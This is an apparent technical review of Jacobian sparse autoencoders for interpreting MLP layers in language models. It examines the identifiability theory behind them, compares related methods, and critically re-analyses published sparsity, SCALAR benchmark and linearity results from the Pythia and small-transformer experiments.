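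But if the first equation had been $x_1 = s_1 - s_2$, the same substitution would give $x_1 = t_1$ and six connections in total, the same number as with the true variables. The second assumption excludes such coincidences. It also excludes every linear map in which an observed variable depends on more than one source, because the slopes of a linear map are the same everywhere. Zheng, Ng and Zhang treat linear mixtures separately, under other conditions.

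The central step of the proof also appears in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023). After relabelling, the estimated map must contain every connection in the true map, and it is not allowed any more, so the two patterns are identical. Suppose changing the estimated $s_2$ also changes $s_1$. In the example, $x_3$ depends on $s_1$ but not on $s_2$, so $x_3$ would depend on the estimated $s_2$. This is a contradiction, because the true pattern has no such connection.

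Zheng, Ng and Zhang don't claim that the world always has this structure. If the microphones are close together in a small part of the park, every microphone records almost every animal, so the fourth assumption fails.

### Recovering less, or knowing more

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* examines what a sparse Jacobian can still recover when the sources need not be independent. For any two groups of observed variables, the hidden variables that affect both groups can be separated from those that affect only one. The pattern of connections can also be recovered, up to relabelling. Recovering individual hidden variables further requires that the connection patterns differ enough from each other, a condition that dense patterns can also meet.

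These theorems require only that the estimated map be no denser than the true one, not that the true map be sparse. This is attractive for language models, where nobody knows how sparse the true interactions are. However, it makes the theorems depend heavily on the technical condition about cancellations. One could always take the observed variables themselves as the hidden ones, which gives a Jacobian with one connection per variable, the sparsest possible. In ICA, the independence of the sources normally rules this out. Without independence, only the condition on cancellations does, and it restricts the estimated map as well as the true one.

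In the paper's image experiments, an L1 penalty on the Jacobian often worked better than one on the latents. On Shapes3D, a set of rendered images with known factors such as colour and shape, the Jacobian penalty raised one model's disentanglement score from 0.484 to 0.575, while the score was 0.477 with the penalty on the latents. But for a diffusion model on another dataset, the Jacobian penalty lowered the score slightly, from 0.676 to 0.667. Each score is an average over three training runs.

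A stronger result is possible when both the inputs and outputs of the map are observed. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) study how to translate one kind of data into another, such as handwritten digits into printed ones, from unpaired samples. They prove that a sparse Jacobian, matching distributions and one correctly paired example determine the translation exactly, with probability one. Sparsity leaves only translations that differ from the correct one by reordering the variables and distorting each separately. Matching the distributions reduces these to a finite number, and a random pair almost surely rules out all but the correct one.

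For an MLP layer, every token supplies an input and its output, so paired examples don't have to be collected separately. But a JSAE has to learn the coordinates on both sides of the layer, whereas Shrestha and colleagues count connections between variables they already know.

### Applying the theorems to a pair of SAEs

Having two learned dictionaries undermines the premise that a wrong basis makes the Jacobian denser. Suppose that the true input and output variables of a linear layer have the Jacobian

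$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This Jacobian has three connections, and its absolute entries sum to 3. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives one rotation of the inputs and another of the outputs that together make the matrix diagonal. After these rotations, the Jacobian has only two connections, with absolute entries of about 1.62 and 0.62. Their sum is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, so the L1 penalty is also lower for the wrong variables than for the true ones. This can't happen as easily in ICA, because the observed variables are fixed.

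A JSAE is less likely to learn the SVD solution for two reasons. A nonlinear layer has a different Jacobian on each token, so one pair of rotations generally can't make all of them diagonal. Each dictionary also has to reconstruct the activations with 32 active latents, and a set of singular vectors would normally need many more. The argument that a JSAE recovers the true features therefore depends on both sparse activations and sparse connections, and none of these theorems covers the two together.

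Sparse activations also have to compensate for having more latents than dimensions. The ICA theorem requires an invertible map, with as many observed variables as sources, and its extensions allow more observed variables but not fewer. Neither covers a dictionary with 32,768 latents for 512 dimensions. Sparse coding theory offers a partial substitute. According to *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), a representation with at most $m$ active latents is unique if the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, is greater than $2m$. With 32 active latents, every set of 64 columns would have to be linearly independent. This is possible in 512 dimensions, but two identical columns would violate the condition.

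That condition makes the latent values unique for a given dictionary, but it does not guarantee that the dictionary is right. Checking the condition is also computationally intractable in general. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet such conditions, and that SAEs' nearly linear encoders are probably too simple to find the solutions the theory covers.

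The other assumptions fit no better:

- **Perfect fit.** The theorems compare maps that reproduce the data exactly. A JSAE can lower its penalty by leaving a densely connected feature out of the dictionary, at some cost in reconstruction.
- **Varying slopes.** The ICA theorem needs the slopes to change from point to point, while a single graph for the whole layer needs them to stay roughly constant. The better a JSAE suits such a graph, the less the theorem covers it.
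- **Counting over all data.** The theorems count a connection if it is non-zero anywhere, whereas the JSAE penalty acts on each token separately.
- **Free combinations of values.** *Diverse Dictionary Learning* assumes that the hidden variables have positive probability density at every combination of values. TopK forbids all combinations with more than 32 active latents.

Even a perfectly trained SAE may not contain the variables the model uses. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries: Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet under an L1 penalty on its latents, including that no feature is active only while another is active. If a model used one variable for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as characters) and another for letters within base64, the letters variable would break this rule. A large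 SAE instead splits base64 into letters, digits and so on. The analysis does not cover TopK or a Jacobian penalty, but if similar pressures apply, the Jacobian penalty can only select among dictionaries that already lack the general base64 variable.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that ordinary SAEs can recover the true features if the dictionary is wide enough, no two feature directions have a positive dot product, and the features are so sparse that more than one is almost never active at once. That last condition is far from 32 active latents per token. The proofs therefore make it plausible that a Jacobian penalty helps, but they don't guarantee it for a JSAE. Evidence has to come from experiments, including the comparison with randomly initialised models.

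### An L1 penalty in image models

The penalty is older than JSAEs. In *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian $L_1$ Regularization*, Rhodes and Lee (2021) added it to a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each image into a few latent variables and reconstructs the image from them. They penalised the derivatives of the pixels with respect to the latents. Because the pixels are fixed, the set-up is closer to ICA than to a JSAE.

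An ordinary VAE already has an implicit penalty on the squared derivatives, which tends to align its latents with the singular vectors of the Jacobian. When two singular values are equal, this penalty doesn't determine the rotation between their singular vectors. To exploit this weakness, Rhodes and Lee built a dataset of images with three identical black dots on a white background, where the dots' movements should have equal singular values. The standard VAE mixed the movements of several dots in each latent. With the L1 penalty, the largest columns of the Jacobian at a sample image mostly showed one dot moving at a time.

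This separation was only local. Rhodes and Lee scored how well each latent matched one true factor, first among similar images and then across the whole dataset. The L1 model did significantly better than the standard VAE on images within 1% of the range of each factor, but was indistinguishable from it over the full range. A latent could follow one dot in some images and another dot elsewhere. The JSAE penalty is also local, but JSAEs also require that few latents be active, which might discourage such switching.

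They also found that too strong a penalty made the model collapse and that raising it gradually helped to avoid this, which may be why Farnik and colleagues also use a warm-up. Estimating the Jacobian one latent at a time increased the training time for ten latents from about 45 minutes to 2.5 hours, and the added time grows roughly in proportion to the number of latents.

### The Local Interaction Basis

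*The Local Interaction Basis*, by Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, was an earlier attempt to find sparse interactions in language models. It used linear algebra instead of a trained penalty and allowed no more features in each layer than the layer has dimensions.

The method starts at the last layer and works backwards. In each layer, it runs principal component analysis (PCA) on the activations, drops the directions with almost no variance and rescales the rest to equal variance. It then computes the Jacobian from this layer to the features of the next one on many data points, stacks the Jacobians into one tall matrix and takes its singular value decomposition (SVD). It uses the right singular vectors as the new axes, scales each by its influence on the next layer and drops those with no influence.

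For a single data point, the SVD always gives the sparsest interactions. For a whole dataset, Bushnaq and colleagues call their choice a guess that they have not proved optimal in all cases. So they tested it by removing the weakest connections until performance fell below a threshold, then compared how many connections were left with how many were left using plain PCA.

| Network | Connections compared with PCA | Features |
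|---|---|---|
| Transformers trained on addition modulo 113 (5 runs) | Fewer across attention in all 5 runs, and across the MLP layer in 3 | No clearer than PCA, but fewer irrelevant ones |
| Small image classifiers (5 runs) | Fewer in every layer and run | One direction for animals against vehicles |
| GPT-2 Small | Slightly fewer in some layers, with noisy results | Four clear position features, the rest mostly unclear |

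The image classifier is the most convincing case. In one run, 25 connections between each pair of layers kept its accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. Setting the animal-vehicle direction to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, so that direction was also causally important. However, the classifier was weak to begin with and had only 60 neurons in each hidden layer.

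In GPT-2 Small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80–95% of the connections with either set of axes before the loss rose by 0.1, which they regard as a large increase. They add that even an improvement from 80% to 90% would not have been enough for their purposes. Their suggested explanation is that the model has more features than dimensions, so no set with only one axis per dimension can separate them.

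JSAEs remove this restriction, but they also replace the SVD with a trained L1 penalty and require sparse activations. If they succeed where the earlier method failed, the larger dictionary may therefore not be the only reason. The earlier method may also have failed because the true interactions in language models are fairly dense.

### Gradients without sparse connections

Derivatives can also help choose features without affecting how they connect. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) were concerned that an ordinary SAE may learn common patterns in the text rather than features that matter to the model. They found that errors of the same size in an activation can differ by up to three orders of magnitude in their effect on the model's prediction loss, depending on their direction.

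Their Gradient SAE changes the rule for choosing active latents. If $\mathbf{z}$ contains the latent values before TopK and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's prediction loss, it keeps the latents with the $k$ largest entries of

$$\mathbf{z} + \beta\,\mathbf{z} \circ \left|\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\mathcal{L}\right|$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries and $\beta$ sets the weight of the gradient. A latent with a small value can therefore stay active if removing it would change the loss a lot. The training loss is still the reconstruction error alone.

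In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, with 32 active latents, 34% of a Gradient SAE's latents were dead, compared with 43% for an ordinary TopK SAE. Adding a latent's direction to the activations also raised the probability of its associated words by more than five times as much, on average, as it did for the TopK SAE. These results are evidence that the latents affect the output, but they don't show how many other latents each one depends on. The gradient gives one number per latent for its effect on the final loss, whereas the Jacobian gives one for every pair of latents. A Gradient SAE can therefore contain influential features that are all densely connected, and a JSAE can contain sparsely connected features that hardly affect the model's predictions.

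## Whether the computation becomes sparse or the Jacobian only smaller

Training with the Jacobian penalty leaves far fewer large derivatives between latents. This alone is weak evidence that each output latent depends on fewer inputs, because the loss includes the size of the derivatives, and the penalty might shrink them all without changing the pattern of connections. Farnik and colleagues examined the distribution of derivative sizes and found that uniform shrinkage explains only a small part of the change. Fillingham and colleagues cut connections in a much smaller model and measured how its predictions changed. Overall, JSAEs did barely better than ordinary SAEs in that test.

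### Large entries in the Pythia models

Farnik and colleagues trained JSAEs on every MLP layer of the Pythia models with about 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. To measure sparsity, they ran the trained JSAEs on 10 million tokens of C4, a collection of web text. Each token had 1,024 active pairs of input and output features, giving 10.24 billion Jacobian entries. They then calculated the share of entries with absolute values above each of several small thresholds.

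In layer 15 of Pythia-410m and layer 3 of Pythia-70m, JSAEs had a much smaller share of large entries than ordinary SAEs at every threshold that matters for the comparison, and Farnik and colleagues describe the reduction as dramatic. When they compare different values of $\lambda$, they use a single threshold of 0.01. How strict that threshold is depends on the model, as their averages for individual pairs of latents show. For each pair, they took the mean absolute entry over the tokens on which it was non-zero:

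| Trained JSAE | Median pair | Mean over pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0133 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0072 |
| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 |

A threshold of 0.01 is just above the median Jacobian entry in Pythia-70m but about 15 times the median entry in Pythia-410m. The share of entries above 0.01 is therefore useful for comparing two dictionaries on the same layer, but not for comparing models.

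The means are higher than the medians because a minority of pairs have much stronger connections than the rest. In Pythia-410m, the strongest entries are around 0.4, nearly 600 times the value for the median pair. So a JSAE's Jacobian is not uniformly small. But these averages are for JSAEs only, and an ordinary pair of SAEs might have a skewed distribution too.

### The cost in reconstruction

Raising $\lambda$ makes the Jacobian sparser but eventually damages the dictionaries. Farnik and colleagues measured the damage in two ways on about 160,000 tokens. They compared the activation vectors with their reconstructions, and they measured how much the model's prediction loss increased when the reconstructions replaced the activations. They divided that increase by the increase from setting the activations to zero. A ratio of 0 means the replacement does not increase the loss, and a ratio of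 1 means it increases the loss as much as zeroing the activations.

At small values of $\lambda$, a JSAE performs much like an ordinary pair of SAEs. When $\lambda$ exceeds 1, all the quality measures get worse in the layers tested in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m. In a range between these extremes, the Jacobian is far sparser and the prediction loss is only slightly higher. The chosen values, 0.5 for Pythia-410m and 1 for the two smaller models, lie in this range.

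The best value of $\lambda$ may vary partly because activations differ in scale. Doubling the activations on both sides of a layer would quadruple the squared reconstruction errors but leave the derivatives unchanged, since the derivatives are ratios of output changes to input changes. Unless the activations are rescaled before training, $\lambda$ would then have to be four times as large to give the penalty the same relative weight.

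Nearly all the damage from a large $\lambda$ occurs in the output dictionary. Farnik and colleagues leave the reason to future work, but the closed form of the Jacobian suggests one. The decoder vectors have a fixed length, so the only vectors in the formula that the penalty can shorten are the output dictionary's encoder vectors. Shortening them harms only the reconstruction of the MLP output. If this is the main reason for the damage, part of the fall in the Jacobian is shrinkage.

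The charts used to choose $\lambda$ understate this damage because they show the effect on prediction loss averaged over the two dictionaries. If the input dictionary is almost unaffected, the average increases by only about half as much as the figure for the output dictionary.

With $\lambda = 1$ in every layer, reconstruction is generally worse in the middle layers than in the early and late ones, and the input dictionary consistently reconstructs better than the output dictionary. Farnik and colleagues suspect that $\lambda$ and the other settings need tuning for each layer. Reconstruction improves with more latents and a larger $k$, although adding latents also produces more dead ones, particularly in the output dictionary.

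### Why a count above a threshold can mislead

Farnik and colleagues anticipate the objection that their count doesn't distinguish a sparse Jacobian from one whose entries are merely small. They imagine two sets of entries, both normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.005. About 62% of the entries in the first set have an absolute value above 0.01, compared with only about 5% in the second. The second set looks much sparser on this measure, even though it is only the first set divided by four.

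A commenter on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* makes the same point about the model. If training only multiplied an MLP layer's output by a small constant, all the derivatives would shrink and fewer would exceed a fixed threshold. The layer would look sparser by that count, even though every output depended on the same inputs as before. The comment was about comparing trained and untrained models, but it applies to any count of derivatives above a threshold.

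*[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* acknowledges that an L1 penalty confounds the count. It suggests first dividing each Jacobian by a norm that depends mainly on the largest entries, but warns that this also has problems and mostly leaves proper evaluation to future work.

### Comparing norms

The paper's main reply to the objection uses a family of norms. Farnik and colleagues treat the Jacobian as one long vector and calculate

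$$\|J\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

for several values of $p$. The L1 norm, with $p = 1$, is the plain sum of absolute entries. As $p$ increases, the largest entries account for more and more of the total, and the L∞ norm is simply the largest absolute entry. If all the entries shrink by the same factor, all the norms fall by that factor. If only the weak entries shrink, the L1 norm falls a lot while the norms with a high $p$ hardly change.

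For example, suppose that a token has 24 strong entries of 0.3 and 1,000 weak entries of 0.02. One could multiply everything by 0.4, or leave the strong entries alone and divide the weak ones by ten:

| | Original | All entries × 0.4 | Weak entries ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 strong entries | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 weak entries | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Share above 0.01 | 100% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
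| L1 norm | 27.2 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| L2 norm | 1.60 | 0.64 | 1.47 |
| L4 norm | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| L∞ norm | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The share of Jacobian entries above the threshold is the same after either change, but the L4 and L∞ norms fall only when the strong entries also shrink.

Farnik and colleagues calculated these norms on a million tokens in layer 4 of Pythia-70m. They found that the Jacobian became slightly smaller, but that most of the change was the kind in the last column. They also rescaled example Jacobians to the same L1 or L2 norm and plotted them, and the JSAE examples still looked sparser.

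This answers the simplest version of the objection well, since multiplying all the entries by one constant could not have changed the norms in this way. But the norm comparison covers only one layer of the smallest model. The same comparison for layer 15 of Pythia-410m, where many of the main results come from, would be more convincing.

The commenter suggested measures that don't depend on scale, such as the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm. In the table, this ratio is 17 for both the original and the uniformly shrunken entries, and about 6 when only the weak entries shrink. *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* replies that the L2 norm depends too much on the majority of entries, and that dividing by the L4 or L∞ norm is more promising. But a single unusual entry can determine the L∞ norm.

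### Unequal shrinkage

All of these norms pool the entries of every output latent, so they cannot rule out that some output latents shrank and others did not. Take two output latents that each depend equally on two input latents, and suppose that training makes the second output latent ten times less sensitive:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.3 \\ 0.03 & 0.03 \end{pmatrix}$$

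The L1 norm falls from 1.2 to 0.66, while the L∞ norm stays at 0.3. The ratio of L1 to L2 also falls, from 2 to about 1.5. By every measure, the Jacobian looks sparser, yet each output latent still depends equally on both inputs. Shortening some of the output encoder vectors would have this effect. Calculating the norms separately for each row of the Jacobian could test for it.

The commenter raised a related problem with the units of a feature. Stretching the model's activations along the direction of an output feature and retraining the SAEs would give the new latent larger values, and its derivatives would grow in proportion. The computation would be the same, but the ratio of L1 to L2 could change. A neutral measure could not depend on how the activations are scaled in each direction, and the commenter had none to propose.

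Even a perfect measure of how concentrated the entries are would not show whether the weak ones can be ignored. Suppose an output latent has one Jacobian entry of 0.3 and 31 entries of 0.02, and all 32 input latents equal 2.5. If the map is linear, the strong input contributes 0.75. Each weak input contributes only 0.05, but together they contribute 1.55 if they all push in the same direction. A graph with just the strong connection would then omit about two thirds of the total. With weak entries of 0.002, it would omit at most 0.155. Reducing the weak entries therefore helps if the strong ones survive, but the direct way to find out which connections are dispensable is to remove them and measure the effect.

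### The SCALAR score

Fillingham and colleagues designed their benchmark, SCALAR, to do this for any pair of SAEs. Their main experiments use a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained to predict the next character in a small collection of Shakespeare's text. Its activation vectors have 64 entries. The dictionaries before and after each MLP layer have 512 latents each, so there are $512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$ possible connections between them.

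To calculate the score, they rank all the connections, keep only the strongest ones, and measure how much the model's predictions change.

1. **Ranking.** For each downstream latent, they estimate how much of its value comes from each upstream latent on a given sample. The method, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along a straight line from all upstream latents being zero to their actual values. They repeat this on 576 sampled points and rank each connection by the root mean square of its contributions.
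2. **Cutting.** They keep the $n$ highest-ranked connections. For each downstream latent, they set to zero all upstream latents that no longer connect to it, decode the rest, run the MLP layer and encode the result. They record only that one latent's value, and repeat the process for the next one. A downstream latent with no remaining connections is zero.
3. **Comparing predictions.** They put the resulting latents back into the model through the output decoder. They then compare the model's next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.
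4. **Measuring the area.** They repeat the cutting and comparison for 35 values of $n$, from 1 to 262,144, averaging over 50 prompts. The score is the area under the curve of KL divergence against $n$. A lower score is better.

With the starting point at zero, the contribution of upstream latent $j$ to a downstream latent $f$ is

$$a_j = s_{x,j}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{x,j}}(t\,\mathbf{s}_x)\,dt$$

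This can detect dependencies that a single Jacobian entry misses. In the earlier example, an output latent was equal to $0.9\,s_{x,1} + \max(0,\; s_{x,2} - 3)$. If $s_{x,2} = 5$, the derivative with respect to $s_{x,2}$ is 0 for the first 60% of the line and 1 for the rest. Its average is 0.4, so the contribution is $5 \times 0.4 = 2$, which is what $s_{x,2}$ adds to the output. Fillingham and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum of five terms. When they ranked the connections again with different random samples, they got almost identical scores.

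The area measures two kinds of error. When all 262,144 connections are present, the only error comes from replacing the real activations with SAE reconstructions. Cutting connections usually adds more. A pair of SAEs with poor reconstructions can therefore get a bad score even if its connections are very sparse.

Half the width of the horizontal axis covers graphs with more than 131,072 connections, which nobody could read. Only 0.4% covers graphs with up to 1,024 connections, although the curve is presumably much higher there. A JSAE that did much better with a few hundred connections but reconstructed slightly worse could therefore score worse overall.

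### Results for each layer

For each MLP layer of the small model, Fillingham and colleagues trained one pair of SAEs with $\lambda = 0$ and twelve JSAEs with different coefficients. They then used the JSAE with the lowest SCALAR score. Written out in full, their scores are:

| Layer | Ordinary TopK SAEs | Best JSAE | $\lambda$ of the best JSAE | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 6,860 | 0.0018 | −602% |
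| 1 | 55,500 | 41,900 | 0.0012 | 24.5% |
| 2 | 156,900 | 141,600 | 0.0033 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 134,700 | 153,600 | 0.0022 | −14.1% |
| Sum | 348,080 | 343,960 | | |

JSAEs did better in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last. Dividing a score by the number of possible connections gives the average KL divergence over the curve. In layer 2, for example, the penalty lowered this average from about 0.60 to 0.54.

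The score for layer 0 became seven times as high, which looks dramatic because it started so low. The increase of 5,880 is less than half the reduction in layer 1. Fillingham and colleagues think the coefficient was probably badly tuned for layer 0, since even the smallest one they tried, 0.001, raised the score sharply. They also suggest that layer 3 may be less suited to this kind of sparsification, because larger coefficients mostly gave worse scores.

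### The published gain of 8.54%

Fillingham and colleagues state in their abstract that JSAEs improve on TopK SAEs by 8.54% ± 0.38% for feedforward (MLP) layers. They describe this as the change in the sum of the scores over all layers. But the sums in the table above differ by only 4,120, a gain of 1.2%.

The likely cause is a mistake with units. In their summary table, the scores for layers 0 and 1 are in units of 10,000, and those for layers 2 and 3 are in units of 100,000. Adding the printed numbers without converting them gives

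$$0.0977 + 5.55 + 1.57 + 1.35 = 8.5677$$

for the TopK SAEs and

$$0.686 + 4.19 + 1.42 + 1.54 = 7.836$$

for the JSAEs. The difference is exactly 8.54%. This gives layer 1, where JSAEs did best, ten times too much weight relative to layers 2 and 3. The same addition also reproduces the published total gain of 19.24% for Staircase SAEs, an alternative design that shares features between dictionaries, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

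As of March 2026, the paper's only version, dated 10 November 2025, contained the 8.54% figure. A caption in its appendix gives a more accurate impression by describing the two methods' performance as similar, apart from the outlier at layer 0.

A gain of 1.2% is also too small to distinguish from noise. If the stated margins for the individual scores are independent, each sum has a margin of about 9,000, more than twice the difference between the sums. Both methods use the same kind of prompts, so their margins may be correlated and the difference could be somewhat more precise than this suggests, but the improvement would still be very small.

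### Choosing the coefficient on the same score

Even the 1.2% is probably too favourable to JSAEs. In each layer, Fillingham and colleagues chose the JSAE with the best (lowest) SCALAR score out of twelve and reported that score, but they had only one ordinary SAE to compare it with. If scores vary randomly between training runs, the lowest of twelve will tend to be below the typical score.

The scores seem to vary in this way. In layer 0, raising the coefficient from 0.0015 to 0.0018 lowered the score from 8,740 to 6,860, but at 0.0022 the score was 10,030. The true effect of the penalty is unlikely to fall and rise over such a narrow range. More training runs for each coefficient would show how much of this variation is chance.

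None of the twelve coefficients would beat the ordinary SAEs if used in all four layers. The best, 0.0018, would give a sum of 359,360, which is 3.2% worse. But JSAEs could be used only in layers 1 and 2, where they help, which would lower the sum to 319,180, an improvement of 8.3%. This is close to the published figure only by coincidence, and it has the same problem of choosing the coefficient on the test score.

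### Separating reconstruction from connections

Fillingham and colleagues also calculated a version of the score that leaves out most of the reconstruction error. They changed only the reference for the KL divergence, from the unmodified model to the model with both dictionaries inserted and all connections intact. This divergence is zero when no connections have been cut, however poor the reconstructions are.

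For the JSAEs that they had chosen with the main score, the results are:

| Layer | Ordinary TopK SAEs | Same JSAE as before | Change | Lowest score of any JSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,510 | 8,870 | +4% | 1,990 |
| 1 | 42,200 | 22,000 | −48% | 8,100 |
| 2 | 102,700 | 70,700 | −31% | 9,500 |
| 3 | 38,600 | 67,100 | +74% | 56,300 |

The gains in layers 1 and 2 are much larger than before. This is good evidence that the penalty can make connections more dispensable, not only shrink the derivatives. If the weak connections had mattered as much as in the ordinary SAEs, removing them should have changed the predictions just as much.

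Worse reconstruction seems to cancel about a third of this benefit in layer 1 and half of it in layer 2. In layer 1, the JSAE lowers the score by 20,200 when measured against the model with dictionaries inserted, but by only 13,600 when measured against the original model. In layer 2, the reductions are 32,000 and 15,300. The fractions are rough because KL divergences don't add up exactly.

The trade-off is clearest at the largest coefficient, 0.01. In layer 2, it lowers the score relative to the inserted dictionaries by 91%, from 102,700 to 9,500, but raises the score relative to the original model from 156,900 to 402,700. The connections are easy to remove, but the dictionaries no longer describe the original layer well. Both scores are needed because the first can be low even when the dictionaries represent none of the computation. For example, if an output dictionary produced the same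 vector on every token, cutting its connections would change nothing, so it would get a perfect first score of zero.

This also affects how to interpret the Pythia results, where Farnik and colleagues measured Jacobian sparsity and reconstruction quality separately. The SCALAR results show that even a modest loss in reconstruction can offset much of the benefit when both count towards the same error. They do not show that this happens in Pythia, because the small model has roughly 2,000 times fewer parameters than Pythia-410m and far smaller dictionaries, and Fillingham and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-2 Small only for Staircase SAEs.

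The layer 0 baseline is odd in this comparison too. The ordinary SAEs score 8,510 relative to the model with dictionaries inserted, nearly nine times their score relative to the original model. For the JSAEs with the five smallest coefficients, the ratio is only between 1.2 and 1.6. The 602% deterioration in layer 0 may therefore be due partly to an unusual or incorrect baseline, as well as to the penalty.

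### The failure in layer 3

Poor reconstruction cannot fully explain the results at layer 3, because the JSAEs did worse there on both scores. Even relative to the model with dictionaries inserted, all twelve coefficients gave higher scores than ordinary SAEs, and the lowest was still 46% higher. Fillingham and colleagues had expected this score to fall as the coefficient increased, and suggest that they may not have tried the right values. But a penalty that directly reduces the derivatives might have been expected to lower the score somewhere in the range they tried.

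A sparse Jacobian can fail this test because the Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, and cutting connections is a much larger change. To compute a downstream latent with one remaining connection, SCALAR sets all the other upstream latents to zero at once. The MLP layer then receives an input that may be very different from its usual inputs, and many of its neurons may have different slopes. Between the original input and this one, weak connections can become strong, or the strong connection can become weak. How often this happens depends on how nonlinear the map between the latents is.

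## Whether the connections are close to linear

The Jacobian predicts the effect of cutting a connection only if the slope stays roughly constant as the input latent falls to zero. Farnik and colleagues checked this by changing one input latent at a time and found few exceptions. But a function can be close to linear in each input separately and still be far from linear when several inputs change together.

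### Varying one latent

On a real token, the test varies one active input latent, holds the other 31 active input latents at their actual values, and records the value of one active output latent. This gives a curve for that pair of latents on that token.

The curve runs from 0 to $\max(5,\, s+1)$, where $s$ is the input latent's actual value. Farnik and colleagues chose this range to cover the values that latents normally take. The median of $s$ is 2.5, and $s + 1$ is below 5 in 92% of cases, so the range is usually 0 to 5.

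In a sample of 10,000 curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% had a shape called JumpReLU and 2% had neither shape. A JumpReLU curve has the form

$$s_{y,i} = a\,g(b\,s_{x,j} + c), \qquad g(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u > d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are constants. The curve is a straight line on one side of a threshold and zero on the other, usually with a jump in between. The output SAE's TopK rule can produce this shape even if the MLP layer is perfectly linear, so the 10% may say more about the SAE than about the model.

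Most of the remaining 2% bend only gradually. Farnik and colleagues also estimated the second derivative of each curve, which is zero for a straight line, and found it effectively zero for the vast majority. They repeated the classification for different layers of three Pythia models and different values of $\lambda$, $k$ and dictionary size, using a million curves per setting. They describe the results as qualitatively the same across models.

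### Lowering a latent by 1

Farnik and colleagues tested the Jacobian's predictions directly in the experiment described earlier, where they lowered an input latent by 1. In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the size of the change in the output latent nearly matched the absolute Jacobian entry for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. The same was true for 97.5% of 10,000 pairs in layer 3 of Pythia-70m. Another 2.1% of the Pythia-70m pairs formed the cluster in which the output latent switches off despite a near-zero entry, and the remaining 0.4% were scattered outliers.

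More pairs pass this test than have straight curves, because many curves only bend or jump outside the interval that the test covers. Suppose an output latent equals $0.6 + 0.2\,s_{x,j}$ when $s_{x,j}$ is above 1, and is zero otherwise:

| Input latent before | Input latent after | Predicted fall in output | Actual fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.96 |
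| 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The pair in the first row passes, but cutting the same connection entirely, as in the last row, has more than twice the predicted effect. For complete cuts, the Jacobian probably fails for between 2.5% and 12% of pairs. The lower figure is the share of pairs that fail when the latent falls by 1, and the upper figure is the share of curves that are not straight.

Each token has 1,024 active pairs, so a rate of 2.1% means that for about 22 pairs per token, the Jacobian shows almost no connection even though a moderate change in the input has a large effect. That is a lot if the token's graph is supposed to have only a few dozen edges.

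However, the 22 failures are probably spread unevenly. An output latent that is barely in the top 32 can drop out after a small change to almost any input. Each output latent has 32 pairs, so a single latent near the threshold could account for all 22 failures. In that case, the graph would be unreliable for the weakest output latent on a token but fairly reliable for the rest, and one could mark the output latents closest to the threshold and treat their connections with caution.

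### Predictions of no change

A pair also passes the test if its Jacobian entry is close to zero and the output latent hardly changes. Such pairs are common in a JSAE because the penalty is designed to produce them.

This makes a high overall success rate easier to achieve. If only 5% of pairs changed noticeably when the input latent fell by 1, predicting no change for every pair would be right 95% of the time, without computing any derivatives. The 97.7% should be compared with that baseline, and the success rate among large entries is more informative than the average over all pairs.

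The published figures for Pythia-70m give some idea of this rate. The pairs in the 2.1% cluster all have near-zero entries, so any failures among large entries must be in the 0.4% of outliers, about 40 of the 10,000 pairs. Even if all 40 were in the half of the sample with the larger entries, less than 1% of that half would fail. This is reassuring for entries of moderate size. But the strongest few hundred entries matter most in a graph, and 40 failures would be a substantial share of those.

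Both tests also leave out output latents that were inactive to begin with.

### Inputs that change together

The preprint's abstract describes MLPs as "approximately linear when rewritten in the JSAE basis". Farnik and colleagues left this sentence out of the abstract of the ICML 2025 version. The curves can't establish this claim, because each one shows the effect of varying only one of the 32 active inputs while the other 31 are held fixed.

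The product $s_{y,1} = s_{x,1}\,s_{x,2}$ passes both tests because it is linear in each input when the other is held fixed. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 3, so the output is 6 and the Jacobian row is $(3, 2)$. Setting either input to zero lowers the output by 6, as the Jacobian predicts. If both are set to zero, the Jacobian predicts a fall of $3 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 12$, but the output falls by only 6.

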